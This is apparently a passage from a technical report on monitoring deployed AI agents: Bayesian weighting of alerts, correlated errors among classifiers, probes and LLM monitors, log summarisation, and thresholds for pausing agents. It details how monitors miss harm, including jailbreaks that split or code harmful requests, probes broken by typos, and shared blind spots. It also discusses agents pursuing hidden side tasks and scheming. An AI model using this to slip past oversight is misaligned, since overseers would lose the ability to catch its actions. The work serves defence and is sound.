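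Old results can still contribute to a prior, with less weight. Suppose A caught 40 of 50 planted cases on the old model and 10 of 25 on the new one. Pooling everything gives a hit rate of 67%, and the new cases alone give 40%. If each old case counts as a tenth of a new one, the estimate is 14/30, or 47%. The right weight depends on how similar the models are, and the company may not know that until it has more results.

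When only the monitor changes, the company can run the old and new versions on the same logs for a while. Reviewers can then learn which version catches more harm and which raises more false alarms by reading only the cases where the two disagree. This comparison does not reveal harm that both versions miss, so the random audits have to continue.

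## Monitors of deployed AI systems and how their errors overlap

Alerts about deployed AI systems come mainly from text classifiers, language models that read transcripts, activation probes, and rules on tool calls, network traffic and logins. A *transcript* is the full record of one AI session, with its inputs, outputs, tool calls and any visible reasoning. These monitors read different data, so they tend to miss different things:

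| Monitor | What it reads | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | The words of a request or an answer | Harm split into harmless-looking pieces or put in coded language |
| Language model | A whole transcript, with or without the agent's reasoning | Anything the transcript leaves out |
| Activation probe | The model's internal activations | Kinds of harm that nobody trained it to detect |
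| Rule | Commands, network connections, logins and permissions | Permitted actions with a harmful purpose |

### Text classifiers

Anthropic protects its Claude models with Constitutional Classifiers, which are language models trained on synthetic examples to recognise exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first version used one classifier for requests and another for answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that this version caused extra refusals in 0.38% of 5,000 sampled conversations.

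*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes two ways around that design. An attacker can split a harmful question across several functions in a program and ask the model to reassemble it, or tell the model to refer to chemicals as food flavourings. Either way, the text that each classifier reads can look harmless. Anthropic therefore switched to a classifier that reads the answer together with the request. Testers found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts on the new design, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the old one. That is about half the rate, but if the two designs were equally weak, a result at least this good would occur about a quarter of the time.

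In the production version, an activation probe checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a text classifier. In a month-long trial on real traffic from December 2025, the probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. The flagged share includes any real attacks, so the false-alarm rate can't be much above 0.05%. Even at this low rate, if one exchange in 100,000 were a real attack, at most 2% of flagged exchanges would be real attacks.

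In this two-stage system, the text classifier never ran on the other 94.5% of traffic, so the lack of an alert from it there is not evidence that an exchange was harmless.

### Language models and probes on the same inputs

Google DeepMind has measured language models and probes on the same kinds of request. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested monitors that look for requests for help with cyberattacks. One was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that read each request and gave a verdict. The others were probes on the activations of the model that received the request. The table shows the results for Flash, for the probe that the team selected for further tests, and for a simple linear probe:

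| Type of input | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Selected probe | Simple linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| *False alarms* | | | |
| Ordinary coding requests | 0.3% | 0.7% | 1.05% |
| Harmless security questions | 14.1% | 6.7% | 11.4% |
| Harmless security conversations | 19.7% | 11.5% | 8.2% |
| Very long harmless prompts | 0.7% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| *Missed attacks* | | | |
| Short attacks | 8.6% | 8.6% | 13.7% |
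| Attacks inside very long prompts | 6.1% | 3.0% | 99.1% |
| Attacks built up over several turns | 13.5% | 26.3% | 63.3% |
| Known jailbreaks | 8.7% | 2.4% | 70.5% |
| Attacks disguised as stories | 20.7% | 42.5% | 47.6% |

An alert's likelihood ratio depends heavily on the harmless alternative. For short attacks, an alert from Flash has a ratio of about 300 when the alternative is ordinary coding, but only 6.5 when it is a harmless security question. The selected probe's ratios are about 130 and 14, respectively. An alert from Flash is therefore stronger evidence than one from the probe in ordinary traffic, but weaker when the customer works in security.

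The simple probe misses nearly all attacks in very long prompts because it averages its score over the whole prompt, which can be a million tokens (words or parts of words) long. A short harmful passage hardly changes that average. The selected probe averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest result. Taking a maximum risks false alarms, since a long prompt has many places where one could occur. One design that relied on the highest-scoring single tokens flagged 82% of the very long harmless prompts.

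Language models can also monitor agents by reading their transcripts. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) used two collections of tests, SHADE-Arena and BashArena, in which an agent has an ordinary task and, in some runs, secret instructions to carry out a second one. Text monitors read everything up to each step except the agent's reasoning and instructions, then gave the step a suspicion score from 0 to 100. The best of them had an AUROC of 97.7% on SHADE-Arena and 97.6% on BashArena, compared with 98.7% and 98.0% for the best probes. As with the detector of hijacked agents, a high AUROC doesn't guarantee a workable false-alarm rate when harm is rare.

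The comparison on SHADE-Arena left out some commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5, because their providers' systems blocked too many requests. A company's monitoring requests could be blocked too, since transcripts of suspicious behaviour often contain text that safety filters reject. The company should record a blocked request as a monitor that did not run, rather than one that ran and raised no alert.

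### What is particular to probes and rules

A probe adds almost no computation because it uses activations the model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a mid-sized model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate language model needs about 8 billion. Probes can still compete on accuracy. In *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025), a probe with 5,377 parameters had an F1 score of 0.87 on a set of harmful and harmless prompts, higher than small commercial language models of the time. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports an average AUROC above 0.91 on realistic data, comparable to medium-sized language models. It also warns that developers must decide in advance which concepts to monitor, and any they overlook become blind spots.

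Probes also fail in ways of their own. *Latent Undertow* (2026) shows that ordinary typing errors can break them. A typo sharply changes the activations at that point in the text, even though the model's answer still reads normally. The effect fades within a few tokens, so a probe that reads only the affected token can go wrong, but one that reads a few tokens later avoids most of the disturbance. Earlier research cited in the paper found that more than 40% of real user inputs contain typing or grammatical errors. A company that rents a model from another provider usually can't run probes because it has no access to the model's activations.

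Rules work best on text with a fixed form, such as the message "permission denied". Dubois and colleagues searched transcripts for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" to find agents that refused a task, and missed clear refusals because models phrased them differently. Rules on network traffic and logins avoid this problem because they use records of what an agent did and don't depend on how it describes its actions. The agent may also be unable to alter these records. For example, a network log can show that an agent sent a large file to an outside server, even if the agent's final report leaves this out.

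The most comparable measured error rates for such rules come from ordinary network security, where some detectors of known attack patterns came close to Axelsson's limit of one false alarm in 100,000 records. Those rates may not apply to AI agents, because an agent that installs programs, runs scripts and searches folders all day looks more like an intruder than an office worker does.

### OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents

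In March 2026, OpenAI described how it uses language models to monitor the coding agents that its staff use. IT Brief UK reports that in five months the system covered tens of millions of trajectories (records of an agent's work). About 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest level, which is meant for behaviour such as coherent scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals of its own.

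If "tens of millions" means 30 million, there was about one moderate alert for every 30,000 trajectories. By the rule of three, the rate of highest-level alerts is probably below 1 in 10 million. Scheming could be more common than that, because the monitor may miss some of it. If the monitor caught one in ten cases of scheming, the upper limit on scheming would be 1 in a million, and if it caught none, the alert count could not be used to estimate how common scheming is. The trajectories also come from a small number of models, and a new model could behave differently.

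The alerts from deliberate tests show that the monitor can catch planted cases, but not what share of them it misses. OpenAI also says that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately. This is better evidence about misses, because the employees found those cases without the monitor, but its strength depends on the number of reports. With 30 reports, for example, the result would be consistent with a miss rate of up to about 10%. Employees also tend to notice conspicuous behaviour, which is probably the easiest kind for a monitor to catch.

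One worry is that OpenAI uses its most powerful models to monitor agents built on closely related ones. A researcher who works on the system has responded that several monitors, including older models, read each trajectory. How much this helps depends on whether the monitors make the same mistakes.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a larger collection of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Random choice is a low baseline because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, but a plausible wrong answer is a common cause of error that makes agreement misleading.

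Two monitors that answer only "harmful" or "harmless" always agree when both are wrong, so for them the question is how often they are wrong on the same case. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure that corrects for chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of yes-or-no cases. If they instead agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5, and each is wrong on 55% of the cases the other gets wrong, rather than the 10% expected by chance. Goel and colleagues extend the measure to questions with several options and to models that give probabilities.

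Both teams found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues found this even after accounting for shared companies and architectures. Sharing a company raised agreement on wrong answers by only about 7 percentage points in the larger collection, and sharing an architecture raised it by about 8.

More recent models show the same pattern. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better answer in each of 400 pairs. They were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three votes were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Using models from different companies made little difference. Among six leading models, the average correlation was 0.42 for pairs from different companies and 0.40 for pairs of Gemini models.

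Mistakes in the reference answers may explain part of this. When models are wrong on only 8% of cases, even a few incorrect reference answers would make them all appear to fail on the same cases. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested this by randomly changing up to 10% of the reference answers, and the correlation barely changed. But the test used smaller models that were wrong more than a third of the time, so incorrect reference answers made up a much smaller share of their apparent errors.

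The errors of leading models had an average correlation of only 0.07 with those of small open-weight models. Adding five small models to the six leading ones raised the effective number of votes from 1.9 to 3.8, but didn't always improve the decision. On the same 400 pairs, the majority of all eleven models was right on 91.5%, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the mixed panel did better, 71.3% against 68.0%. The differences are small enough to be chance, but they show why a weak monitor should have a low weight even if its errors are independent.

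This gives some support to OpenAI's use of older models, since an older, weaker model may add more new evidence than another of the strongest ones. The support is indirect because four of the five small models came from companies with no leading model in the test, whereas OpenAI's older models may share training data with its newer ones.

Unanimous verdicts are also less reliable than they seem. In Kohli's test of nine models, all nine gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items, and that answer was right 90.9% of the time. If the models' errors had been independent, it would have been right about 99.99% of the time.

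Changing a monitor's prompt seems to reduce the overlap in errors less than changing its model. The 21 combinations of models and prompts in *SynthAVE* were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, and a new prompt added little compared with a new model family. But a new family may not always reduce the overlap, since *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that errors were more strongly correlated within families on one dataset and between families on another. A company needs to measure the overlap on its own cases, especially because these studies used questions and pairs of answers, not logs of rare harm.

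A monitor can also share mistakes with the agent it monitors. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. Part of the explanation, according to Kim and colleagues, is that a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer. An agent that deletes a lock file to finish its task might get past a monitor that also treats the lock as an obstacle. Several such monitors would all raise no alert, and the absence of alerts would be weak evidence that the agent had done nothing wrong.

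### Whether probes count as separate evidence

Interpretability tools, which examine what happens inside a model, could provide evidence that a monitor reading only text cannot. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested this with two models that both denied having the same hidden goal. Only one had been trained to have the goal, so its denial was a lie. With the reasoning removed, the two models' transcripts had the same structure, which left a text monitor with essentially no way to tell them apart. A probe caught 94% of the lies with a false-alarm rate of 3%, a likelihood ratio of about 31.

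The researchers trained their probes on about 153,000 transcripts labelled by whether the model stated something it believed to be false. To use a probe on an agent that says nothing about its conduct, they add a question after each step, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They then supply the answers "Yes" and "No" themselves and compare the probe's scores. If the probe scores "No" as much more like a lie than "Yes", the step is suspicious.

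This method should make different errors from a text monitor. An agent that wipes a database by mistake, believing it has followed instructions, might not set off the probe, because "No" would be an honest answer. A text monitor could still detect the deletion. An agent that knowingly hides a harmful act behind ordinary-looking commands may get past the text monitor but not the probe.

However, the wording of the question matters. On BashArena's long runs, general questions caused false alarms, so the researchers asked specifically about a hidden side task. A reviewer who doesn't know what kind of harm to expect would find it harder to choose such a specific question. Earlier comparisons cited by Hollinsworth and colleagues also had mixed results. Probes matched or beat text monitors in several, but in one, tools that read activations did not help an AI system that audits other models, and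 in another, probes failed to detect hidden goals.

Cunningham and colleagues measured the overlap more directly. On about 7,000 exchanges from attempts to obtain weapons information, the scores of a probe and a text classifier were less strongly correlated than the scores of two text classifiers. Combining the probe with a text classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two text classifiers. The researchers chose the weights on the test data, which makes the results look somewhat better than they should, but equal weights worked almost as well for the probe and text classifier.

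That comparison shows that probes and text classifiers often miss different attacks. It doesn't show whether they raise false alarms on different harmless exchanges, which matters more when harm is rare. In the invented company, shared false alarms caused most of the fall in the combined ratio from 8,000 to 560. Probes and text classifiers could well share false alarms, because Cunningham and colleagues trained both on the same synthetic examples, and the probe's labels came from a text classifier. Harmless chemistry questions may therefore set off both, although the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

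Kramár and colleagues' error rates also suggest different strengths, since Flash misses fewer attacks disguised as stories and the selected probe misses fewer known jailbreaks. But separate error rates don't show how often both monitors miss the same attack. For attacks disguised as stories, both would miss 8.8% if their misses were independent, and up to 20.7% if the probe also missed everything Flash did. The result of combining the monitors is more useful evidence. When the probe decided clear cases and passed the uncertain 8% to Flash, the overall error was lower than for either monitor alone, though the error bars were wide.

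A company can measure shared false alarms on ordinary traffic. At the rates in the table, the selected probe would flag 7,000 of a million ordinary coding requests and Flash would flag 3,000. If their errors were independent, both would flag the same 21 requests. If the company instead found 1,500 shared false alarms, Flash would have a 21% chance of a false alarm once the probe had fired, and its alert would then have a likelihood ratio of about 4 instead of 300. This assumes that the two monitors detect attacks independently, which the company could check by planting attacks.

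### Monitors that compare runs

Most of these monitors judge one exchange or one agent run at a time. Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) also compare whole runs with one another in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*. They tested an early AI system for checking company accounts in 220 runs with synthetic documents, some of which contained planted errors. *Within-run monitors* compared the documents in a single run, *cross-run monitors* compared each run with the others, and a *structural monitor* checked whether the parts of the system worked together properly.

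A cross-run monitor calculates how many standard deviations a run's average score lies from the average of all other runs, and usually raises an alert at two. It excludes the run itself from the comparison because an unusual run would distort both the average and the standard deviation. For example, if nine runs score about 80 with a standard deviation of 2 and a tenth scores 70, the tenth lies five standard deviations below the others. If it were included, it would appear to lie only 2.4 below.

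The within-run monitors raised a large and nearly constant number of minor alerts. The cross-run monitors raised far fewer, but 24% of those were rated critical, and they came from faults that affected only some runs. The structural monitor found the same defect in every run. Fixed rules then sent 243 critical findings to people and 10,210 minor ones to automatic tracking, so reviewers had to read only about 1 in 43 findings. This reduction doesn't show that the severity ratings were correct.

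The monitors could not distinguish runs with planted errors from runs without them, because the system's own defects hid the difference. An alert had a likelihood ratio of about 1 for those errors, so it was worthless as evidence of them. Boston and colleagues conclude that a company should repair such defects before it relies on monitors to find individual errors. Their system was at an early stage, and a more mature one might give clearer signals. A company can check this with little effort by planting errors in some runs and comparing how often its monitors fire with and without them.

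## Using language models to summarise logs and alerts

A user who asks an AI model to click a button on a website may be testing that website or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. A single click looks the same in both cases, so a monitor that judges one exchange at a time raises no alerts for a Bayesian sum to add up. One alternative is to have a language model read all of the user's activity and write the assessment itself.

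### Anthropic's hierarchical summarization

The click farm is an example from Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*. Anthropic published the method in February 2025, four months after it launched a feature that lets Claude operate a computer. It works in four steps:

1. A language model summarises each interaction, meaning one prompt and Claude's response. It condenses up to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images into a few hundred tokens that cover the user's intent, any real-world outcomes and details such as the language used.
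2. The model reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a usage summary. This describes the different kinds of use and their potential harms, with citations to representative interactions.
3. The model assigns a harm tier, following instructions that define each tier and give examples. It can do this for one interaction or for a user's whole record.
4. A reviewer reads the usage summary. If it seems to show a violation, the reviewer opens the cited interactions and a random sample of others, and Anthropic may then warn or ban the user.

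Anthropic's staff compared summaries of interactions with the original interactions, which came from real use and from the company's own tests. They rated 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to judge harm. Sumers and colleagues do not say how many summaries the staff checked.

Even if only 2% of summaries are incomplete, the omissions can matter. A user with 300 interactions would have about six incomplete summaries. A click farm would still be obvious from the other 294, but a single request for malicious code might be missing from the record.

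Usage summaries were harder to check because they contain inferences about many interactions, but reviewers found them highly reliable. Anthropic measured how well users' harm tiers matched the reviewers' judgements but did not publish the figures. Like any review of flagged cases, the procedure was unlikely to reveal a harmful user whose summary looked innocent.

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) says the company also uses the method to look for harmful cyber activity, but gives no new error rates. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adapts the method to study how AI agents change during training. A model shortens each record from about 50,000 tokens to 10,000, summarises the records in batches of 36, and proposes hypotheses from the 50 batch summaries. *Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026)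 cites a study in which combining hierarchical and sequential monitoring helped weaker models monitor stronger agents.

### Patterns across users and within one run

Hierarchical summarisation usually covers one user at a time. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes another Anthropic system, which looks for patterns across many users. A language model summarises each conversation, software groups conversations with similar summaries, and a model names the groups and arranges them in a hierarchy. In one large group, many accounts had asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules on its own, but staff found that the accounts were working together and removed them.

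Clio normally discards small groups of conversations to protect privacy, for example those with fewer than 50, according to *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper about extracting private information from Clio's output. Anthropic switches this filter off for safety work, but Clio is still a poor tool for finding a single case of extreme misuse because it looks for recurring patterns.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 synthetic conversations with known topics. It assigned 94% of them to the correct category out of 20. In a similar test with harmful topics, it assigned 84% correctly, probably in part because Claude was evasive about such material. Staff also checked summaries of 200 real conversations and found that 96% were accurate. The model's main error was leaving out some requests from long conversations that covered several topics, although it usually kept the more harmful ones.

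Clio can also reveal common causes of false alarms. For each group of conversations, Tamkin and colleagues compared how often Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged it with how worrying Claude rated it. They found that the classifiers had wrongly flagged conversations about CVs and about the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. A company could add such topics to a Bayesian network as harmless explanations for alerts. But the comparison relies on Claude's ratings being correct, and Anthropic describes its classifiers as versions of Claude, so mistakes that Claude and the classifiers share could be missed.

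Transect, released in October 2026, analyses individual agent runs that are too long for a person to read. It puts recorded facts, such as token use and messages from the human operator, on the same timeline as a language model's labels for what the agent was doing (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, *Transect*, 2026). A reviewer can trace any label or event back to its place in the transcript.

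They demonstrated it on a run in which an agent wrote a machine-learning paper and generated almost 13 million tokens, mostly through helper agents. The labelling model marked only 2 of the main agent's 580 outputs as "hypothesising". The agent may have formed few hypotheses, or the model may have missed some because it could give each output only one main label.

The model labelled every output five times and gave the same label all five times for about 82% of them. Pilditch and colleagues did not compare these labels with human labels, so the accuracy of the model's labels is unknown.

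### Summaries compared with Bayesian scores

A language model can report a harm that nobody anticipated. Anthropic's instructions to its model did not list attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, but the model flagged them because the instructions also told it to watch for other obvious harms. A Bayesian network without a hypothesis for explosives could only divide the probability among the hypotheses it had. One success is not enough to estimate how often the model would catch unforeseen harms. Anthropic could estimate this by planting several kinds of harm that it had left out of the instructions.

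Citations let a reviewer confirm that an event happened, but they don't show how much it influenced the model's conclusion. With a Bayesian sum, the reviewer can remove one alert and see how the probability changes, but still has to open the log to find out what set off the alert.

Harm ratings also can't be read as probabilities. In Clio's manual check of 200 conversations, Claude's ratings of potential harm, from 1 to 5, had a rank correlation of 0.84 with human ratings. Claude and the human raters broadly agreed on the order, but a rating of 4 could correspond to a 5% chance of real harm or a 50% chance. To convert ratings into probabilities, a company would have to count how often reviewers confirm harm at each level.

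Repeated evidence is a problem for both language models and Bayesian sums. A model that reads 40 summaries of a broken script retrying a forbidden command may correctly report one fault or wrongly report a determined attempt to break the rules, and nobody can see how much weight it gave to the repetition. In a Bayesian sum, an engineer can find the double counting and correct it.

The same problem arises if the model reads monitor A's alert together with the text that caused it, because a high harm tier then partly repeats A's evidence. If the company adds the tier to a Bayesian sum, the tier's likelihood ratio should take A's alert into account, as B's ratio of 1.4 did in the example with shared errors.

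Omissions do more damage when several checks use the same summary. Nagarajan and colleagues had a language model turn each of 900 agent transcripts into a factual record, or ledger, without telling it which rules would be checked later. A second copy of the model then judged each rule from the ledger alone. On four of eight sets of rules, this was significantly more accurate than having the same model reread the whole transcript. There was no significant difference on the other four.

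The ledgers worked less well when the evidence was in long outputs or depended on the wording of a message. For agents that operated a computer, the AUROC was 0.77 with the ledger and 0.90 with the full transcript. If the ledger leaves out a fact, every later check will miss it. Nagarajan and colleagues did not test agents that try to keep evidence out of the ledger, and they advise companies to keep the original transcripts.

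Reading every conversation can be cheap when the conversations are short. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that Clio could process 100,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each for about $49. The same calculation gives about $720 for transcripts of 28,000 tokens, the typical length in one of Nagarajan and colleagues' datasets. On that dataset, a single check with a ledger used slightly more tokens than rereading the transcript, but eight checks used only about a fifth as many as rereading it for each check. Adding up likelihood ratios costs almost nothing, although the company has to pay for the audits and planted cases used to estimate the ratios.

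### How well language models combine evidence

A language model could give a probability instead of a harm tier. Whether that probability is reliable depends on the model and the information it has.

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that larger and more capable models tend to follow Bayes' rule more closely. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) reports that models departed from the rule by responding inconsistently to conflicting evidence and by becoming less confident when given irrelevant evidence, which should not change a probability.

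*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how much of its original opinion a model keeps when it receives new evidence. Bayes' rule gives the log prior odds a weight of 1, but on an arithmetic test the weight was between 0.20 and 0.65 in all nine models. The weight was higher when the new value came from a user than when the same value came from a tool, so a finding's source may affect how much it changes a model's opinion.

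Giving the prior too little weight is a serious error when harm is rare. Suppose a model underweighted the invented company's base rate but gave an alert from monitor A its correct ratio of 16. Its estimate of the probability of harm would be 15% with a weight of 0.65 and 80% with a weight of 0.20, while the correct figure is 1.6%. Models may handle a stated base rate better than their own first guess at an arithmetic answer, so a company should test this on its own cases.

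The most encouraging results come from Filbry, Melo and Gal's *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026). They invented worlds with eight kinds of protein and six possible experiments, and gave language models the prior probabilities and the exact rules linking proteins to results. After each experiment, the model had to state the probability of each protein.

When the models answered immediately, without reasoning, their probabilities were poor. Newer models often picked the right protein but gave it far too much or too little probability. When they could reason first, they came close to the exact answers. A harder version required a numerical simulation, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reported results from simulations it had not run. Once it could run its own code, its results closely matched the correct calculation.

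Filbry and colleagues also asked models about related future events. When they asked each question in a separate chat, the answers usually broke basic rules of probability, such as the rule that the probabilities of all possible outcomes must add up to 100%. When they asked the questions in one chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the rules in three of 30 scenarios, and Gemma 4, a smaller model, broke them in one. A company that has a model assess each case in its own chat may therefore get probabilities that are not comparable.

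In the protein test, the models received every likelihood they needed, but a model that reads monitoring alerts usually has to estimate them. If its estimates left out the fact that monitors A and B share errors, it could apply Bayes' rule correctly and still report 88.9% instead of 35.9% after three alerts.

### A combined design

A company could use the language model to find and describe the evidence and a separate program to weigh it:

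1. Software merges repeated alerts and groups the others into cases.
2. The language model reads each case and lists its findings, with a link from each one to a log entry.
3. The model proposes hypotheses that would explain the findings, including harmless ones.
4. Software checks that the log entries exist and groups findings that come from the same event, so that they count only once.
5. A Bayesian calculation weighs the hypotheses, using the company's measured rates and allowing for shared errors.
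6. A reviewer receives the probabilities, together with the findings and the weight of each, and can correct them.

In the third step, a model that proposes a hypothesis after reading the evidence can tailor it to fit every detail, so the hypothesis should start with a low prior. Nobody will have measured the monitors' alert rates under that hypothesis either, so the calculation can only give a rough range until someone investigates.

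The model's findings also have error rates. In the earlier example, the probability of harm is 91% if monitors A and B both fire and the workspace contains no security training material. Suppose a language model searches the workspace and finds none. If the model misses the material in 2% of the workspaces that contain it, the probability of harm falls to about 50%. If it misses 10%, the probability is 18%. Most workspaces that set off both monitors contain the material, so even a low miss rate produces many false reports that it is absent. The company therefore has to validate the model's findings as it would the output of any other monitor.

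Nagarajan and colleagues tested parts of this design. One model extracted facts and a second judged them, but the second gave a suspicion score from 1 to 10 without an explicit calculation. On rules that combined several facts, the system caught 60% of violations when the false-alarm rate was allowed to reach 10%. The likelihood ratio was therefore about 6, lower than for the invented monitors A, B and C.

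BED-LLM, a system for choosing informative questions, is closer to the full design because it fixes much of the probability model outside the language model. Filbry and colleagues compared it with reasoning models that updated their own probabilities, and the two performed about equally well. They concluded that such strict control may no longer be necessary, but they still recommend keeping an explicit record of the model's beliefs so that its probabilities stay consistent between chats and people can inspect them.

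Their comparison did not involve monitoring alerts. For alerts, an external calculation also has the advantage that it can use hit rates and false-alarm rates from the company's own audits and planted cases. A language model cannot work out these rates from the logs of a single case.

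## From a probability to a decision

Whether a reviewer should pause a workspace depends on both the probability of harm, here 35.9%, and how serious each kind of mistake would be.

### The action threshold

Let p be the probability of harm, F the cost of acting on a harmless workspace and M the cost of leaving a harmful one alone. If the company acts, its expected cost is (1 − p) × F, because acting is a mistake only when the workspace is harmless. If it does nothing, its expected cost is p × M. Acting is cheaper when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which is the same as

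p > F / (F + M)

In terms of odds, the company should act when the posterior odds exceed F / M.

M includes only the harm that acting would prevent. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, warns that an agent may complete an action before monitoring identifies a concern, and that stopping the agent does not undo what it has done. If an agent has sent out half of a customer's files, only the other half counts towards M.

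Suppose that, for the invented company, pausing a harmless workspace is as bad as leaving a harmful one running. The threshold for pausing is then a 50% probability that the workspace is harmful. After alerts from all three monitors, the company would pause the workspace if it used the independent sum of 88.9%, but not if it used the corrected figure of 35.9%. The two figures lead to different decisions only if a missed case is between about one eighth and 1.8 times as bad as a needless pause. Above that range, the company would pause the workspace whichever figure it used, and below it, the company would leave the workspace running.

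If a missed case did 100 times as much harm as a needless pause, the threshold would be about 1%, and an alert from monitor A alone would justify a pause. The company would pause about 500 harmless workspaces to stop 8 harmful ones. This would be worthwhile, since the needless pauses would do 500F of harm and stopping the harmful workspaces would prevent 800F. But this assumes that the five-hundredth pause does no more harm than the first, which is doubtful when one customer in twenty loses service at once.

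The rule uses a single probability even when the company is unsure of the base rate. Suppose it considers base rates of 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% equally likely. Their average is 0.37%, and a likelihood ratio of 560 raises that to 67.5%. A company that ignored its uncertainty and used only the middle rate would get 35.9%, and would leave the workspace running when it should pause it.

### Actions between doing nothing and pausing

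Most companies have milder options than a pause. Suppose that a review always finds the truth but takes some time, during which a harmful agent does a fifth of its damage. Cutting the workspace's outside connections during the review prevents most of that damage but disrupts legitimate work. The costs might be:

| Action | Cost if harmless | Cost if harmful | Cheapest when the probability of harm is |
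|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | 0 | 100 | below 2.5% |
| Review it while it runs | 2 | 22 | 2.5% to 40% |
| Cut outside connections and review | 12 | 7 | 40% to 93% |
| Pause it at once | 100 | 0 | above 93% |

With these options, the company should review the workspace at a probability of 35.9%, and at 88.9% it should also cut the connections. An immediate pause isn't justified at either probability, because a less disruptive action taken now prevents most of the harm.

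The correction for shared errors matters more for workspaces that only A and B flag. If the errors were independent, each of these workspaces would have a 14.0% probability of harm, and the company would review all 248. The correct probability is 1.1%, which is below the threshold for review.

OpenAI recommends similar tiers to developers whose agents can take sensitive cybersecurity actions. It advises them to compare each proposed action with the approved scope, deny unauthorised actions and hold ambiguous or high-risk ones for human approval. If no review is available for a held action, the system should block it.

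Alerts can also lead to changes in the model itself. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, the company tracks flags during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward. OpenAI uses the flags to help decide whether to continue or modify the training.

### The value of one more check

Another check is worth running only if at least one possible result would change the action. A second copy of monitor A would be useless, because it would always repeat A's answer.

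Searching the workspace for security training material is far more useful. After three alerts, finding none would raise the probability of harm from 35.9% to 99.6%, because such material causes nearly all the false alarms that A and B share. Finding some would lower it to 1.7%.

To put a value on the search, suppose the company can only pause the workspace or leave it alone, and either mistake carries a loss of 100. Without the search, the company leaves the workspace alone, at an expected loss of 35.9. With the search, it pauses the workspace only if there is no material, and the expected loss falls to about 1.2. The search is therefore worth almost 35, or about a third of the loss from a needless pause.

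The company must subtract the cost of the search and any harm done in the meantime. If a harmful agent did a fifth of its damage during the search, the expected harm from the delay would be 0.359 × 20, or about 7, and the search would still be worthwhile. The search would also remain useful despite some errors. If it missed the material in 10% of the workspaces that contain it, finding none would still mean an 84% probability of harm.

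### Ranking cases when review time is short

When reviewers can't open every case above the threshold, they should start with those where an hour of work prevents the most harm:

priority = probability of harm × harm that a review would prevent / hours needed

If all cases are equally serious and take equally long to review, this ranks them by probability. Otherwise the order can change. With equal review times, a 5% chance that an agent will delete a customer's backups, a harm rated 1,000, outranks a 36% chance of a harm rated 100. If the backup case takes three hours to review and the other takes one, the other comes first.

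In the version of the example with shared errors, about 15 workspaces have an alert from C and at least one other monitor. At half an hour each, a reviewer can check them all in one day and will find, on average, 4.2 of the 10 harmful workspaces. Checking the 248 workspaces that only A and B flag would take another 124 hours and turn up an average of 2.8 more.

An automatic check can make that second group manageable. Suppose software searches all 248 workspaces for training material and misses it in 2% of those that contain it. A person would then open only the workspaces where the software found none. There would be about eight of these, including 2.7 of the 2.8 harmful ones.

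OpenAI arranges its internal monitoring in a similar way. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four successive layers: activation probes, a model that reviews the agent's behaviour, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report, explains that the later layers use more computation and that, in sensitive work, the last layer compares the transcript with network logs before deciding whether to alert a person.

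Diario TI reports that OpenAI also sends the second layer a random 5% of the traffic its probes do not flag, because it is still testing whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. A company that ranks cases for human review should likewise set aside some hours for random audits.

### What false alarms do to reviewers

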